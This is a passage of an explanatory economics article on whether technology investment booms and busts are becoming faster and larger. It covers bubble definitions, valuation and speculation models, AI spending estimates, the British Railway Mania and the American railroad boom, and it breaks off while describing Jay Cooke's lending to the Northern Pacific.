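# Boom-bust cycles in technology investment and whether they are getting faster and larger

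## What are a technology boom, a bust and a bubble?

A technology boom is a large, fast rise in the share prices of firms tied to a new technology, in spending on that technology, or in both. A bust is the fall in prices or spending that follows. American railway companies borrowed heavily in the nineteenth century to build lines ahead of demand, and many went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds, according to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025). Internet shares soared in the late 1990s and collapsed after March 2000. Artificial intelligence has drawn a similar surge of money since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. As of early December 2026, AI shares have been falling for weeks, but nobody knows how that boom will end.

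Whether technology booms and busts are getting faster and larger is disputed, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Faster" can mean that booms come closer together or that each one is shorter. "Larger" can refer to prices, spending or the harm a bust causes. "Bubble" also has two established meanings, which apply to different events.

### Prices, spending and debt

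EconoFact distinguishes booms in financial markets from booms in the real economy. In a financial boom, investors put in money because they hope prices will keep rising, until their mood changes. In a real boom, firms race to build a network and then find they have built far more than customers currently need. The two usually happen together, as they did with the railways and the internet. Stock exchanges record the share prices, while company accounts record the building as capital expenditure, or capex, which is a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings and chips. Share prices and capex can peak in different months or even different years, so the date of a boom's peak depends partly on which record a historian uses.

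The usual measure of a fall in prices is the drawdown, the percentage drop of a price or index from its highest point. Investors call a drawdown of at least 10% a correction and one of at least 20% a bear market. An index that rises from 100 to 200 and then falls to 150 has a drawdown of 25%, although anyone who bought at 100 is still up 50%.

The harm from a drawdown depends heavily on leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets. If an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of her own money and $50 of borrowed money, and the shares then halve in value, she loses all her own money. Any further fall puts the lender's money at risk. *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of Quinn and Turner's (2020) history of financial bubbles, describes how investors sell to repay their loans, which pushes prices lower, and how unpaid loans spread the losses to banks.

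### How a small change in belief can double a price

A share is overpriced when it costs more than its fundamental value, which economists define as the present value of the profits that its owners can reasonably expect to receive. Present value accounts for money next year being worth less than money now. For example, an investor who requires a return of 9% a year will pay $1 today for $1.09 a year from now. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, expresses fundamental value as the sum of expected dividends, each discounted in this way.

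Take a share that will pay its owner $6 of profit next year. At a required return of 9%, that first payment is worth about $5.50 today. If profits grow by 3% a year, the second payment is $6.18, worth about $5.20 today, and each later payment is worth roughly 5.5% less than the one before it. The shrinking series adds up to a finite sum, and there is a short formula for it, which finance textbooks such as OpenStax's teach as the constant-growth model:

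value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With growth of 3%, the share is worth $6 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = $100.

With growth of 6%, it is worth $6 ÷ (0.09 − 0.06) = $200.

Next year's profit is the same in both cases, but the price doubles because investors expect growth of 6% instead of 3%. Evidence about which belief is correct arrives slowly. In the fifth year the faster-growing firm would earn $7.57 a share and the slower one $6.75, a difference of 12%, compared with a 100% difference in price. If investors then go back to expecting 3%, the price halves, again with hardly any change in the firm's profit.

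Changing the required return can have the same effect. At 3% growth, investors who will accept a 6% return instead of 9% should also pay $200, which is one reason interest rates matter so much to share prices.

The formula only works when growth stays below the required return, and it assumes that growth continues forever, which inflates optimistic valuations. If profits grow by 6% for ten years and by 3% after that, the share is worth about $122. Most of the doubling therefore depends on beliefs about the distant future, for which nobody has data. Payne and Finch (1999) want teachers to stress this weakness. Analysts largely know the next dividend, so the reliability of the estimate depends on their guesses about growth and the required return.

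### Two meanings of "bubble"

In the more common meaning, a bubble is a boom in which prices exceed fundamental value. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025) classified 122 academic papers on bubbles and found a definition in 110 of them. Of those, 92 relied on fundamental value in some form. To find that value, 41 explicitly discounted expected future payments, while 27 took it as given.

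The rival definition relies on price movements alone, so it needs no estimate of value. Quinn and Turner follow the economic historian Charles Kindleberger in calling any steep, extended rise in price a bubble if a steep fall follows. They prefer this definition because arguments over fundamental value can go on without settling whether an episode was a "real" bubble, and because it assumes nothing about causes, which leaves them free to investigate them. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, make a similar choice for a practical reason. They can test for a reversal with only a price series, whereas a test for overpricing requires a valuation model that captures expected profits and investors' differing beliefs.

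The $6 share can fit one meaning of "bubble" without fitting the other. Suppose the company has invented something, investors have good reason to expect 6% growth, and the price goes from $100 to $200. Then rivals copy the invention, sensible investors cut their forecast to 3%, and the price returns to $100. On a chart this is a textbook bubble, but nobody paid more than the evidence justified. Baumann and Janischewski note that other economists had already recognised this pattern, in which an innovation commands a high price until competitors imitate it.

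A share can also be overpriced and never fall. Investors might bid it up to $200 on a rumour when the evidence supports $100, and a lucky discovery might then raise its true worth to $200. Price histories cannot reveal such luck, but they do contain large booms that were not soon followed by a bust. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) gives the example of American health-sector shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, rose by more than 65% a year on average for the next three years, and had no significant drawdown until 1981.

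Some economists doubt that overpricing on this scale lasts long enough to matter. If a share trades above its fundamental value, well-informed investors can profit by selling it, and their selling should bring the price back down. Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?* sets out this reasoning. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with it, has a stricter definition of a bubble than either of the usual ones. He defines it as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", so a price rise followed by a crash that nobody could have forecast does not qualify. This definition is useful to investors, who need to identify a bubble before prices fall, but less useful to historians counting crashes.

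In *The AI boom*, European Central Bank economists Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) expect a correction in AI-related shares whether or not today's prices are rational. If prices are rational, they expect the fall to come because a new technology starts as a risk to a few firms and later becomes a risk to the whole economy, so investors require a higher return. In the example above, raising the required return from 9% to 12% brings the $200 share back to $100, with expected growth still at 6%. A fall in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that they had been overpriced.

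In November 2026 Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said of AI that "it's already a bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). He was referring to the sums going into infrastructure, and "already" only makes sense if by "bubble" he meant excess rather than a reversal. A crash in 2027 would make AI a bubble in Quinn and Turner's sense without proving him right about 2026. The direct way to test his claim is to compare the price with the profits that owners eventually receive. Baumann and Janischewski estimate that this takes about 30 years, so even the dot-com shares of 2000 cannot be fully tested until about 2030.

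### Closer together, quicker, or bigger

The claim that booms are coming closer together means that the number of years between one boom's peak and the next is shrinking. Testing it requires a long list of booms, identified by the same rule for the whole period, but the list is bound to be short, and five booms give only four gaps. The list also depends on how finely the researcher divides the economy. Using standard industry categories, Greenwood and colleagues detect four separate run-ups in the late 1990s, in software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment, all of which were part of the dot-com boom. Counting them separately would make booms appear closer together at the end of the century.

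Another problem with a list of famous episodes is that it measures only the time between memorable busts. Goetzmann (2015) warns in *Bubble Investing* that focusing on crashes that followed a boom makes the bad outcomes stand out, and that many booms never went bad.

The speed of each boom and bust can be measured by its build-up time, from the start of the boom to its peak, and its unwinding time, from the peak to the low point. These times can shrink even if the spacing between booms stays the same. For example, booms might arrive every thirty years, with the early ones taking a decade to build and the later ones three years. Peaks and low points are easy to date afterwards, but starts are not, because a boom usually grows out of an ordinary rise and someone has to decide where the boom began. Until it is clear that AI shares have peaked, their build-up time is provisional and their unwinding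 time cannot be measured.

Describing the size of a boom and bust takes at least three kinds of measure. Price measures are the percentage rise to the peak and the drawdown after it. The measure of spending is the investment share, which is a country's annual spending on the technology's infrastructure divided by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Measures of harm include lost output, lost jobs and failed banks. People who call a boom the biggest ever often mean only one of these measures, or a different one. For example, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told Tech Brew (2025) that the AI bubble was probably bigger than the dot-com one, based on how far prices had drifted from expected profits.

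Quinn and Turner argue that the harm a bubble does depends on its size and on how closely the asset is tied to the rest of the economy, above all through banks. A huge boom that shareholders funded from their own savings could do less damage than a modest one funded by bank loans, so record spending alone is not enough to predict the economic damage.

### Why dollars and index points mislead

Falls in stock indexes are easier to compare in percentages than in points, because a point is a smaller share of a larger index. On 4 December 2026 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 396 points and the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, fell by 109, but the Dow's percentage loss was smaller, at 0.77% against 1.47%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 586 points that day,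 or 2.37%. In March 2000, when that index stood at 5,000, the same 586 points would have been a fall of nearly 12%. Percentage gains and losses are not symmetric, though, since a 50% fall undoes a 100% rise.

Money totals have a similar flaw, which grows large over two centuries. An economy that grows by 5% a year, including inflation, doubles about every 14 years and is more than 900 times its original size after 140 years. If each generation spent the same fraction of its income on the technology of the day, every boom would still set a new record in dollars, and booms would seem to keep getting larger.

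Comparing booms by their share of the market instead of their dollar value can reverse their ranking. Fortune (2026) reports calculations by Paul Marsh of London Business School that railways made up 63% of the value of the US stock market in 1900, while technology companies made up 37% at the end of 2024. In dollars, the technology companies were worth far more. Marsh's comparison is rough, because the stock market of 1900 left out much of the economy and "technology" in 2024 covers much besides AI.

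GDP is a steadier measure to compare spending against, because it covers the whole economy whether or not firms have listed their shares. But GDP estimates for the nineteenth century are reconstructions, and the spending and the GDP have to cover the same territory, so worldwide spending by American companies should not be divided by American GDP alone. A single year's share can also give a misleading idea of a boom's total size. A boom that peaks at 3% of GDP but lasts two years absorbs at most 6% of a year's output, while one that runs at 2% for eight years absorbs about 16%.

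## Why do new technologies set off investment booms that end in busts?

Economists disagree about whether a boom and bust requires anyone to make a mistake. In some models, investors who weigh the evidence well still push prices far up and then far down. In others, the boom depends on overconfident buyers. Most models deal only with share prices, so they do not explain why firms also lay more cable or build more data centres than customers need.

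### How a technology's success can lower its share price

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a technology that only a few small firms use at first. Nobody knows how productive it is, and investors learn by watching those firms' results. If the results are good enough, the rest of the economy makes a costly and irreversible switch to the technology.

At first, the uncertainty raises the small firms' share prices. The share in the earlier example will pay $6 next year and is worth $100 if investors require a 9% return and profits grow by 3% a year. If growth is instead equally likely to be zero or 6%, the share is worth about $67 in the bad case and $200 in the good one, an average of $133. Expected growth is still 3%, but the uncertainty has added a third to the price. Investors ask for little compensation for this risk while the firms are tiny,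 because someone who owns a little of everything would lose very little if they failed.

As a technology such as railways or the internet becomes likely to spread through the whole economy, a disappointment would hurt most firms at once, and investors cannot avoid that risk by spreading their money around. They therefore require a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares. Good news about productivity outweighs this effect early in the boom, but later the added risk becomes the larger influence and share prices fall, even though the technology is succeeding. European Central Bank economists used the same reasoning when they predicted a correction in AI shares.

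Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of an economy that could adopt a new technology, and it did so in only about 2% of them. In those histories, the new firms' prices rose and then fell, on average, for about five years. Across all 50,000, investors earned the return they had expected, so nobody could have profited by predicting the fall. The bubble shape appears because historians look back at the technologies that were adopted.

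The theory's most distinctive prediction is that the beta of a new technology's shares should rise sharply before adoption, if the technology's risk is spreading to the whole economy. Beta measures how strongly a group of shares moves with the rest of the market. A group with a beta of 2 typically moves 2% when other shares move 1%. Pástor and Veronesi found that the beta of the Nasdaq index rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. The beta of American railway shares also rose, from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58%, while other shares fell by 34%.

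The railway evidence is thin. Before 1848, no month has usable returns for more than five railway shares, and the 1857 low came during a banking panic. Pástor and Veronesi also date adoption partly from the share prices they want to explain. They cite a test of their theory by Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips, who studied American industries from 1972 to 2004. The results supported the theory in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones, which makes it harder to apply to AI, where five companies do most of the building.

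The model also cannot explain overbuilding, because its investors put a negligible sum into the technology before adopting it. Pástor and Veronesi accept that firms laid far too much optical fibre in the 1990s and that irrationality may have contributed.

### Reaching the edge of the market

*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) derives a crash from the simpler assumption that investors can see that a market is growing but not how large it will get.

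Suppose a firm earns $5 a share every year, with no expected growth. Investors require a 10% return, so the share is worth $50. A new technology then opens up a market of unknown size. Profit will grow by 20% a year until the market is full and then stay flat forever. After each rise, there is a 25% chance that it was the last. The share is worth 20 times the coming year's profit while growth may continue, and 10 times once it has ended.

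| Coming year's profit | Price if growth may continue | Price if the market is full |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $100.00 | $50.00 |
| $6.00 | $120.00 | $60.00 |
| $7.20 | $144.00 | $72.00 |
| $8.64 | $172.80 | $86.40 |

An investor who pays $144 for a share will collect $7.20 and then own a share worth $172.80 or, if the market turns out to be full, $86.40. The chance of a full market is 25%, so on average she ends up with $158.40, exactly 10% more than she paid, which makes $144 a fair price. If the market is full, the share price falls by 40% just as annual profit rises by 20%. She could not have known the market's limit before the firm reached it.

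After this crash the share is still worth more than the original $50. Zeira considers this typical of real episodes and cites the crashes of 1929 and 1987. For 1929 this is true only of the immediate crash, since American share prices went on to lose about 80% of their real value in three years. A single discovery that growth has ended does not easily explain such a long slide.

In Zeira's fuller model, firms add equipment as fast as they can until more would add nothing to output, and then stop. Spending collapses, but all the equipment stays in use, so the model explains a crash in prices and a sudden halt in building but not why thousands of miles of cable would sit idle.

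Zeira also applies the idea to investors, whose numbers are just as hard to foresee. When buying shares becomes easier or cheaper, new people enter the market and prices rise until the supply of newcomers runs out. The number of American shareholders grew from 30 million in 1980 to 47 million in 1985, before the 1987 crash. In Chile, which began freeing its financial markets in 1974, real share prices rose tenfold from the end of 1975 to June 1980, then fell about 60% by early 1983. These cases fit the theory, but he chose episodes that ended in crashes and did not count reforms that weren't followed by one.

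### Buying in order to resell

Pástor, Veronesi and Zeira all assume that investors interpret the evidence the same way. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, instead divide investors into two groups that each trust their own source of information too much. They also rule out short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them to bet on a fall in price.

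Suppose Ann and Ben both think a share is worth $100 today. They know that after news next year, one of them will value it at $120 and the other at $80, and that each is equally likely to be the optimist. If Ann owns the share, she will either value it at $120 herself or be able to sell it to Ben for $120. Ignoring interest, she should therefore pay up to $120 now, and so should Ben. The price is 20% above what either of them thinks the share is worth today, because it includes the value of being able to resell.

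This theory accounts for the heavy trading that often accompanies high prices. Scheinkman and Xiong cite evidence that internet stocks made up as much as 20% of the dollar value of trading in American shares in the late 1990s, but never more than 6% of the market's total value. The theory can also explain why some companies were worth less than their own stakes in internet subsidiaries. Investors may disagree strongly about a subsidiary but much less about the whole group, because one division's loss can be another's gain.

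The theory explains the bust less well than the boom. In the model, overpricing rises as opinions diverge and falls as they converge, and prices have no tendency to build to one large peak and then collapse. A new technology could cause an initial surge of disagreement, but the model does not generate that surge itself.

Professional investors may hold on to a share they know is overpriced, which lets a boom continue. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain why in *Bubbles and Crashes*. In their model, enthusiastic buyers keep the price rising after it has passed fundamental value. Informed investors notice this one after another, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last. No single investor can burst the bubble, so it lasts until enough of them have sold.

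An investor who knows a share is overpriced compares the gain from waiting to sell with the risk of a crash. Suppose the price is rising 1.25 percentage points a month faster than money in the bank, and a crash would cut it by 30%. Holding the share is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of a crash in the coming month is below about 4% (1.25 divided by 30). If informed investors notice the overpricing at times far enough apart, they never sell in large enough numbers to end the boom, and it continues until something else stops it. Minor news can also set off a crash, because investors all see it at the same moment and can sell together.

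Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, held technology shares he knew were overvalued. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said after heavy losses, and he resigned in April 2000. But the Tiger hedge fund, which refused to buy technology shares, closed because its returns could not keep up.

Abreu and Brunnermeier explain why a bubble lasts, but not why it exists. They assume that some buyers believe in permanently faster growth and that early selling does not affect the price. *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty* (Doblas-Madrid, 2012) notes that critics had objected to both kinds of assumption in such models, and offers a version in which all investors are rational.

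### Building to keep up with a rival

Competition can lead firms to overbuild even when they agree about the size of the market. For example, two firms might compete for $100 billion of profit, before construction costs. A small data centre costs $20 billion and a large one $40 billion, and two small ones could serve every customer. Firms that build the same size split the market equally. If only one builds large, it wins 80% of the market because it never has to turn customers away. The table shows each firm's profit after construction costs, in billions of dollars.

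| | Firm B builds small | Firm B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds small** | A: 30, B: 30 | A: 0, B: 40 |
| **Firm A builds large** | A: 40, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |

A earns $10 billion more by building large, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore build large and earn $10 billion each, although they could have earned $30 billion each by building small. They have spent twice as much as they needed to spend to serve their customers. If the market turns out to be worth $70 billion instead of $100 billion, each firm loses $5 billion, whereas each would still have made $15 billion if both had built small.

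With these costs, building large pays only if the bigger builder wins more than 70% of the market. If it won 60%, both firms would build small and there would be no race. A race can explain excess capacity but not a boom in share prices, because shareholders who saw the race coming would expect lower profits.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be in a winner-take-all race. It cites a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that firms in such a research contest together invest more than is best for them as a group. The five hyperscalers are building for overlapping customers, and each may be counting on a share of the market that they cannot all win.

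### AI spending as a rational bet

In their main argument, however, Wachter and Wachter assume that AI companies are investing sensibly and work out what their managers must believe. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on capex in 2022, before the surge. If all of that spending replaced old equipment, and equipment lasts about four years, their total stock was worth about $620 billion. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027.

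In the model, firms want equipment in proportion to its productivity. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, they want *m* times as much of it. For simplicity, the Wachters assume that firms do all their expanding in the first year, while also replacing a quarter of the old stock. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. The four years of spending therefore add up to:

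2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*]

Solving this gives *m* ≈ 2.7. The stock grows from $620 billion to about $1,667 billion, which costs roughly $1,202 billion in the first year and $417 billion in each of the other three. If AI's productivity has risen by a factor of less than 2.7, the investment loses money.

The jump applies only to the AI sector, which was about 3% of the economy before the boom, so on its own it would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. Economists who estimate AI's effects task by task expect much less. Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The Wachters also allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. If both happen, the gain in GDP reaches 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not estimate it from data.

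Spending could collapse in this model even if the managers were right. If no further jump comes, firms need only replace worn-out equipment, and annual spending settles at about $441 billion, roughly 60% below the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. This fall would happen without any overbuilding or disappointed customers. As in Zeira's model, the bust comes from firms finishing their expansion.

The estimate of 2.7 depends heavily on spending that has not happened yet. The 2027 figure makes up 44% of the total, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year when the Wachters wrote. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the same formula would give about 2.4.

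Companies' spending on AI reflects what their managers believe about its value, and they may be wrong. If AI turns out to be less useful than they think, customers will not pay enough to cover the cost. The Wachters expect that share prices would then fall and some firms might miss interest payments or go bankrupt. They write that if the productivity gain fails to appear, the build-out "will be the largest misallocation of capital in history". As of June 2026, they had found evidence of the gain in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

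If the firms are racing, 2.7 overstates even what managers can consistently believe, because it adds together plans that cannot all succeed. The Wachters therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and the implied jumps range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Large expected gains thus do not depend on adding the companies together, but these figures still measure only expectations. They could also be too low, since cautious managers may be investing less than the technology justifies.

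### Would any of this make cycles faster or larger?

These theories give almost no reason to expect booms to come closer together. Most take the arrival of a new technology as given, although Carlota Perez tries to explain the timing with her theory of recurring surges. Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices a 4% chance each year of another productivity jump after 2030, or about one every 25 years, but they assume this chance stays constant. Zeira's account of new investors is a partial exception, because cheaper access to markets can start a boom without new technology, but each group of newcomers can enter only once.

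There is a better case that each boom is becoming quicker and larger. When Pástor and Veronesi shortened the time to adoption in their model from eight years to six, share prices rose higher and fell further. The average fall in the ratio of share price to book value (the value of a firm's assets in its accounts) grew from 2.9 to 4.5 and took 2.7 years instead of five. Greater uncertainty about the technology also made the rise and fall larger. The model links faster adoption to shorter and larger cycles, but it cannot show whether adoption is speeding up.

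Faster growth has a less certain effect in Zeira's model. In the example above, raising growth from 20% to 30% a year, with the same 25% chance that growth stops, would deepen the crash from 40% to about 62%. But faster growth should also fill a market sooner. If the chance of stopping rises to match, the crash stays close to 40% but arrives earlier.

Faster communication could make bubbles smaller. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a bubble lasts because informed investors notice it at different times. If news now reaches them all at nearly the same moment, they should sell sooner, before the price has risen as far. *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash* (2005) argues that busy economies produce more information, so investors react quickly when good times end but slowly when a recovery begins. This explains why crashes are faster than booms, but not why either should be faster than in the past.

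Cheap trading does not explain much of the overpricing either. In Scheinkman and Xiong's calibrated example, a trading tax of more than 1% reduced overpricing by only about 10%, though it cut trading volume far more. By the same logic, the long fall in trading costs should have raised trading volume much more than overpricing.

As companies grow richer, they can afford to build more, so races between rivals could become more expensive. But firms that expect to cover their costs will not knowingly spend more than the profits they are competing for. Overbuilding would grow as a share of GDP only if those expected profits grew faster than the economy or firms wasted a larger share of them on the race.

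## What happened in the technology booms before the internet?

Economic historians have built indexes of railway and bicycle shares from the weekly price tables in Victorian newspapers. The indexes show how far prices rose and fell and how long each move took, so they are mainly useful for judging whether booms are getting faster or larger. They are weaker evidence on whether booms are becoming more frequent, because historians studied the famous ones first. For example, *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a little-known British boom that added about as much track as the famous one of the 1840s.

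### The British Railway Mania of the 1840s

Britain's first railway boom followed the success of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. In the mid-1830s Parliament authorised 59 more railways with about £36 million of capital. Share prices then collapsed, but a few years later the new lines were earning good profits. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that this experience misled the investors of the 1840s, who had already seen the doubters proved wrong once.

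The second boom began in 1843, when the economy was recovering and safe investments paid little. By April 1844, the government's 3% perpetual bonds had reached face value for the first time in over a century, so a buyer earned only 3% a year. Railways were cutting fares and filling their trains. Between 1843 and 1846, third-class traffic on the ten largest lines nearly tripled and passenger receipts rose by 41%, although the lines grew only 25% longer. Campbell (2010) calculates in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* that established railways' dividends rose from 4.3% of shareholders' capital at the start of 1843 to 7.2% by July 1847.

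Promoters rushed to copy them. A new railway needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Companies lodged 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and 562 in 1845, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). Parliament considered each batch the following year. It authorised 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, when it passed 263 railway Acts.

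#### Buying a railway with a 10% deposit

Almost all the money came from private investors. A new company typically asked for a deposit of about 10% of a share's full price and collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, as it built the line.

Suppose a railway company issues £50 shares for a £5 deposit, with the other £45 due when the company calls for it. If investors decide that a fully paid share would be worth £55, the part-paid share should sell for about £10, ignoring interest, because the buyer must pay the remaining £45. A 10% rise in the value of a fully paid share has doubled the original subscriber's money. If a fully paid share would be worth only £45, the part-paid share is worth nothing. Below that, the subscriber owes more than the fully paid share would be worth.

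Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, found this effect in the share prices of new railways. In 1845, people who subscribed to a new company and sold on its first day of trading beat the railway index by an average of 107%. He estimates that they would have beaten it by about 7% if they had paid in full at the start. Paying in instalments therefore explains most of the large profits that drew attention at the time.

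Partly paid shares also allowed promoters to start far more railways than investors could immediately afford. At the end of 1845, the stock market listed 186 new railway companies, whose shares committed investors to pay £158.0 million. Investors had so far paid £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the railways. The remaining £142 million was nearly three times the government's annual budget.

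#### The rise and the long fall

Campbell and Turner's index of all railway shares rose 98%, from 1,000 in January 1843 to a peak of 1,984 on 8 August 1845. Shares in railways that were already running trains before the boom rose by 72%. An index of twenty large companies outside the railway industry rose by only 15%, so the boom was in railways rather than the whole market.

Prices stayed near the peak for two months, then fell by 18% by the end of November 1845. That autumn, many new schemes threatened established lines with competition, the Bank of England raised interest rates, and potato blight and a poor harvest hurt the economy. Nobody has separated the effects of these events on share prices. Parliament passed more railway Acts in 1846 than in any other year, after share prices had started to fall.

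Railway shares held fairly steady through 1846, then slid from January 1847 until the index reached 673 on 19 April 1850. The index fell 66% from its peak over more than four and a half years, while the rise had taken 31 months. Railway companies' construction spending peaked much later than share prices, at about £44 million in 1847.

The calls for money helped turn a drop in railway share prices into a long decline. Campbell examined 971 calls between 1843 and 1850 and found that in the week a company made a call, its shares fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares. Over five weeks the average loss was 4.7%, so about half of the initial loss was temporary. These figures may understate the damage, because many shareholders raised the money by selling other railway shares, which would have lowered the index Campbell used for comparison. *The Economist* described this in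 October 1848, writing of "a constantly diminishing number of buyers".

Some investors stopped paying the calls on their shares. An Act of 1845 let a company either sue them or confiscate their shares. Campbell found that investors defaulted more often when a call was larger than the value of the share after payment, which suggests that some regarded the deposit as the most they could lose.

Charlotte Brontë was less able to abandon her investment because she owned shares in an established line, the York and North Midland. The shares originally cost £50 and rose to £120. By late 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted that the company would pay a dividend. By then, Charles Darwin's main railway holding had fallen about 55% from its peak.

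Popular histories often give bigger numbers than any of these indexes. The investment blog post *The Railway Bubble vs. the AI Bubble*, from A Wealth of Common Sense, reports that railway shares rose by 500% and then fell by 85%. Part-paid shares in individual companies could easily have moved that much, but the broad index did not. An older, narrower index of established lines, which historians used before Campbell and Turner's, fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, close to the fall in Campbell and Turner's index.

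#### Why the traffic forecasts failed

Odlyzko blames the disaster on bad forecasts of demand. Railway promoters employed "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already moving along a proposed route and scaled up the total to allow for journeys that a railway would create. This method had worked well in the 1830s. Odlyzko compared the forecasts that six prominent railways made in 1836 with their results in 1843 and found the forecasts remarkably accurate.

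However, the forecasting method assumed that each new railway would compete with coaches and canals. By 1845, many proposed lines would be competing with other railways, including some not yet built, and two lines could both count the same passengers. Forecasts that looked reasonable individually could then add up to more travel than the country would pay for.

Railway profits were thin enough to make this mistake serious. In 1845 the average line had cost about £35,000 a mile to build and took in about £3,470 a mile each year, or 10% of its construction cost. If, for illustration, running the trains used up 40% of that revenue, the owners were left with 6% of the construction cost. A new line that cost the same to build but had half the traffic would leave them only 3%, even if its running costs also halved. Actual dividends fell similarly. The established railways had to share traffic with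 newcomers and often bought up the weaker ones, and their dividends had fallen to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

Campbell agrees that investors failed to foresee this but disputes that they priced railways irrationally. He estimates that, at the peak, fully paid shares in the new railways would have cost at most 18% more than shareholders' total contribution. Companies in other industries were yielding 4.5%, so a new railway had to pay a dividend of about 5.3% to match them. Dividends on established lines were rising and would reach 7.2%, and 85 new lines promised an average of 7.9% in their prospectuses, so the shares looked cheap.

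He also compared railway shares with those of other companies in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares looked significantly overpriced in 68 of those weeks, but in only four once he allowed for dividend growth over the next few years. Investors seem to have forecast dividends well in the short run but badly in the long run. Prices were therefore consistent with what investors believed, but this does not show that their beliefs were sensible. Odlyzko argues that they were not, because reliable figures on demand were available and a few people, including the politician James Morrison, used them to predict poor profits.

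The Mania fits poorly with Pástor and Veronesi's theory that shares fall because a successful technology becomes a risk to the whole economy. In *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested whether growing risk of this kind could explain the British prices and found little evidence that it could.

Naive investors don't explain much either. Campbell and Turner found from lists of subscribers that clergymen and women together supplied 1.2% of the capital, although satirists mocked clergymen and widows for gambling on railways. Merchants supplied 31%. But the lists name only the original subscribers, not the people who later bought shares from them, and the list for the peak of the boom omits anyone who subscribed less than £2,000.

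#### What became of the railways

Shareholders' committees in 1849 found false accounts at several companies under George Hudson, the most powerful railway chairman of the day. At one of them, the Eastern Counties, managers had "squared" expenses to produce the dividend they wanted. Committees at other companies found little serious wrongdoing, so fraud probably made the losses worse without causing the boom.

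Several leading railways announced in October 1848 that they would abandon much of their planned building. Historians usually estimate that about a third of authorised lines were never built, though the exact share depends on which years they count. Companies built 6,220 miles under the Acts of 1844 to 1846, which is 77% of the mileage Odlyzko gives for those years, or 66% if the total also includes the 1,354 miles that Parliament authorised in 1847.

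Most of the construction went ahead despite the fall in share prices. Even in 1850 railways spent more than in any year before 1845, because a line had to be finished before it could earn anything. Larger companies absorbed many of the smaller ones, and much of the network remained useful for generations. *The Economist* concluded in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country mechanically but "great failures" commercially.

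### The American railroad boom of 1868 to 1873

The United States built railroads largely with borrowed money. The end of the Civil War in 1865 and the completion of the first transcontinental line in 1869 set off a rush to open up the west. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that the network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans.

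Low traffic was more dangerous for a railway financed with bonds than for one financed with shares. A British railway with low profits could cut its dividend and survive, though its shareholders would suffer. An American railroad owed its bondholders a fixed sum whatever it earned. If it had borrowed $10 million at 7%, it owed $700,000 a year in interest, and earning only $600,000 in a year could bankrupt it.

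By the autumn of 1872, railroad finances were weak. Companies had built competing lines through thinly populated states, and barely 100 of 350 railroads were paying dividends. War between France and Prussia in 1870 had disrupted European markets and reduced the supply of foreign money.

Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had meanwhile promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. He had sold government bonds to the public with great success during the Civil War, but by the start of 1873 he had raised only $14 million for the railroad. Unwilling to abandon it, he began lending it his bank's money. His depositors could ask for their cash at any time, while the railroad would need years to earn enough to repay the bank.

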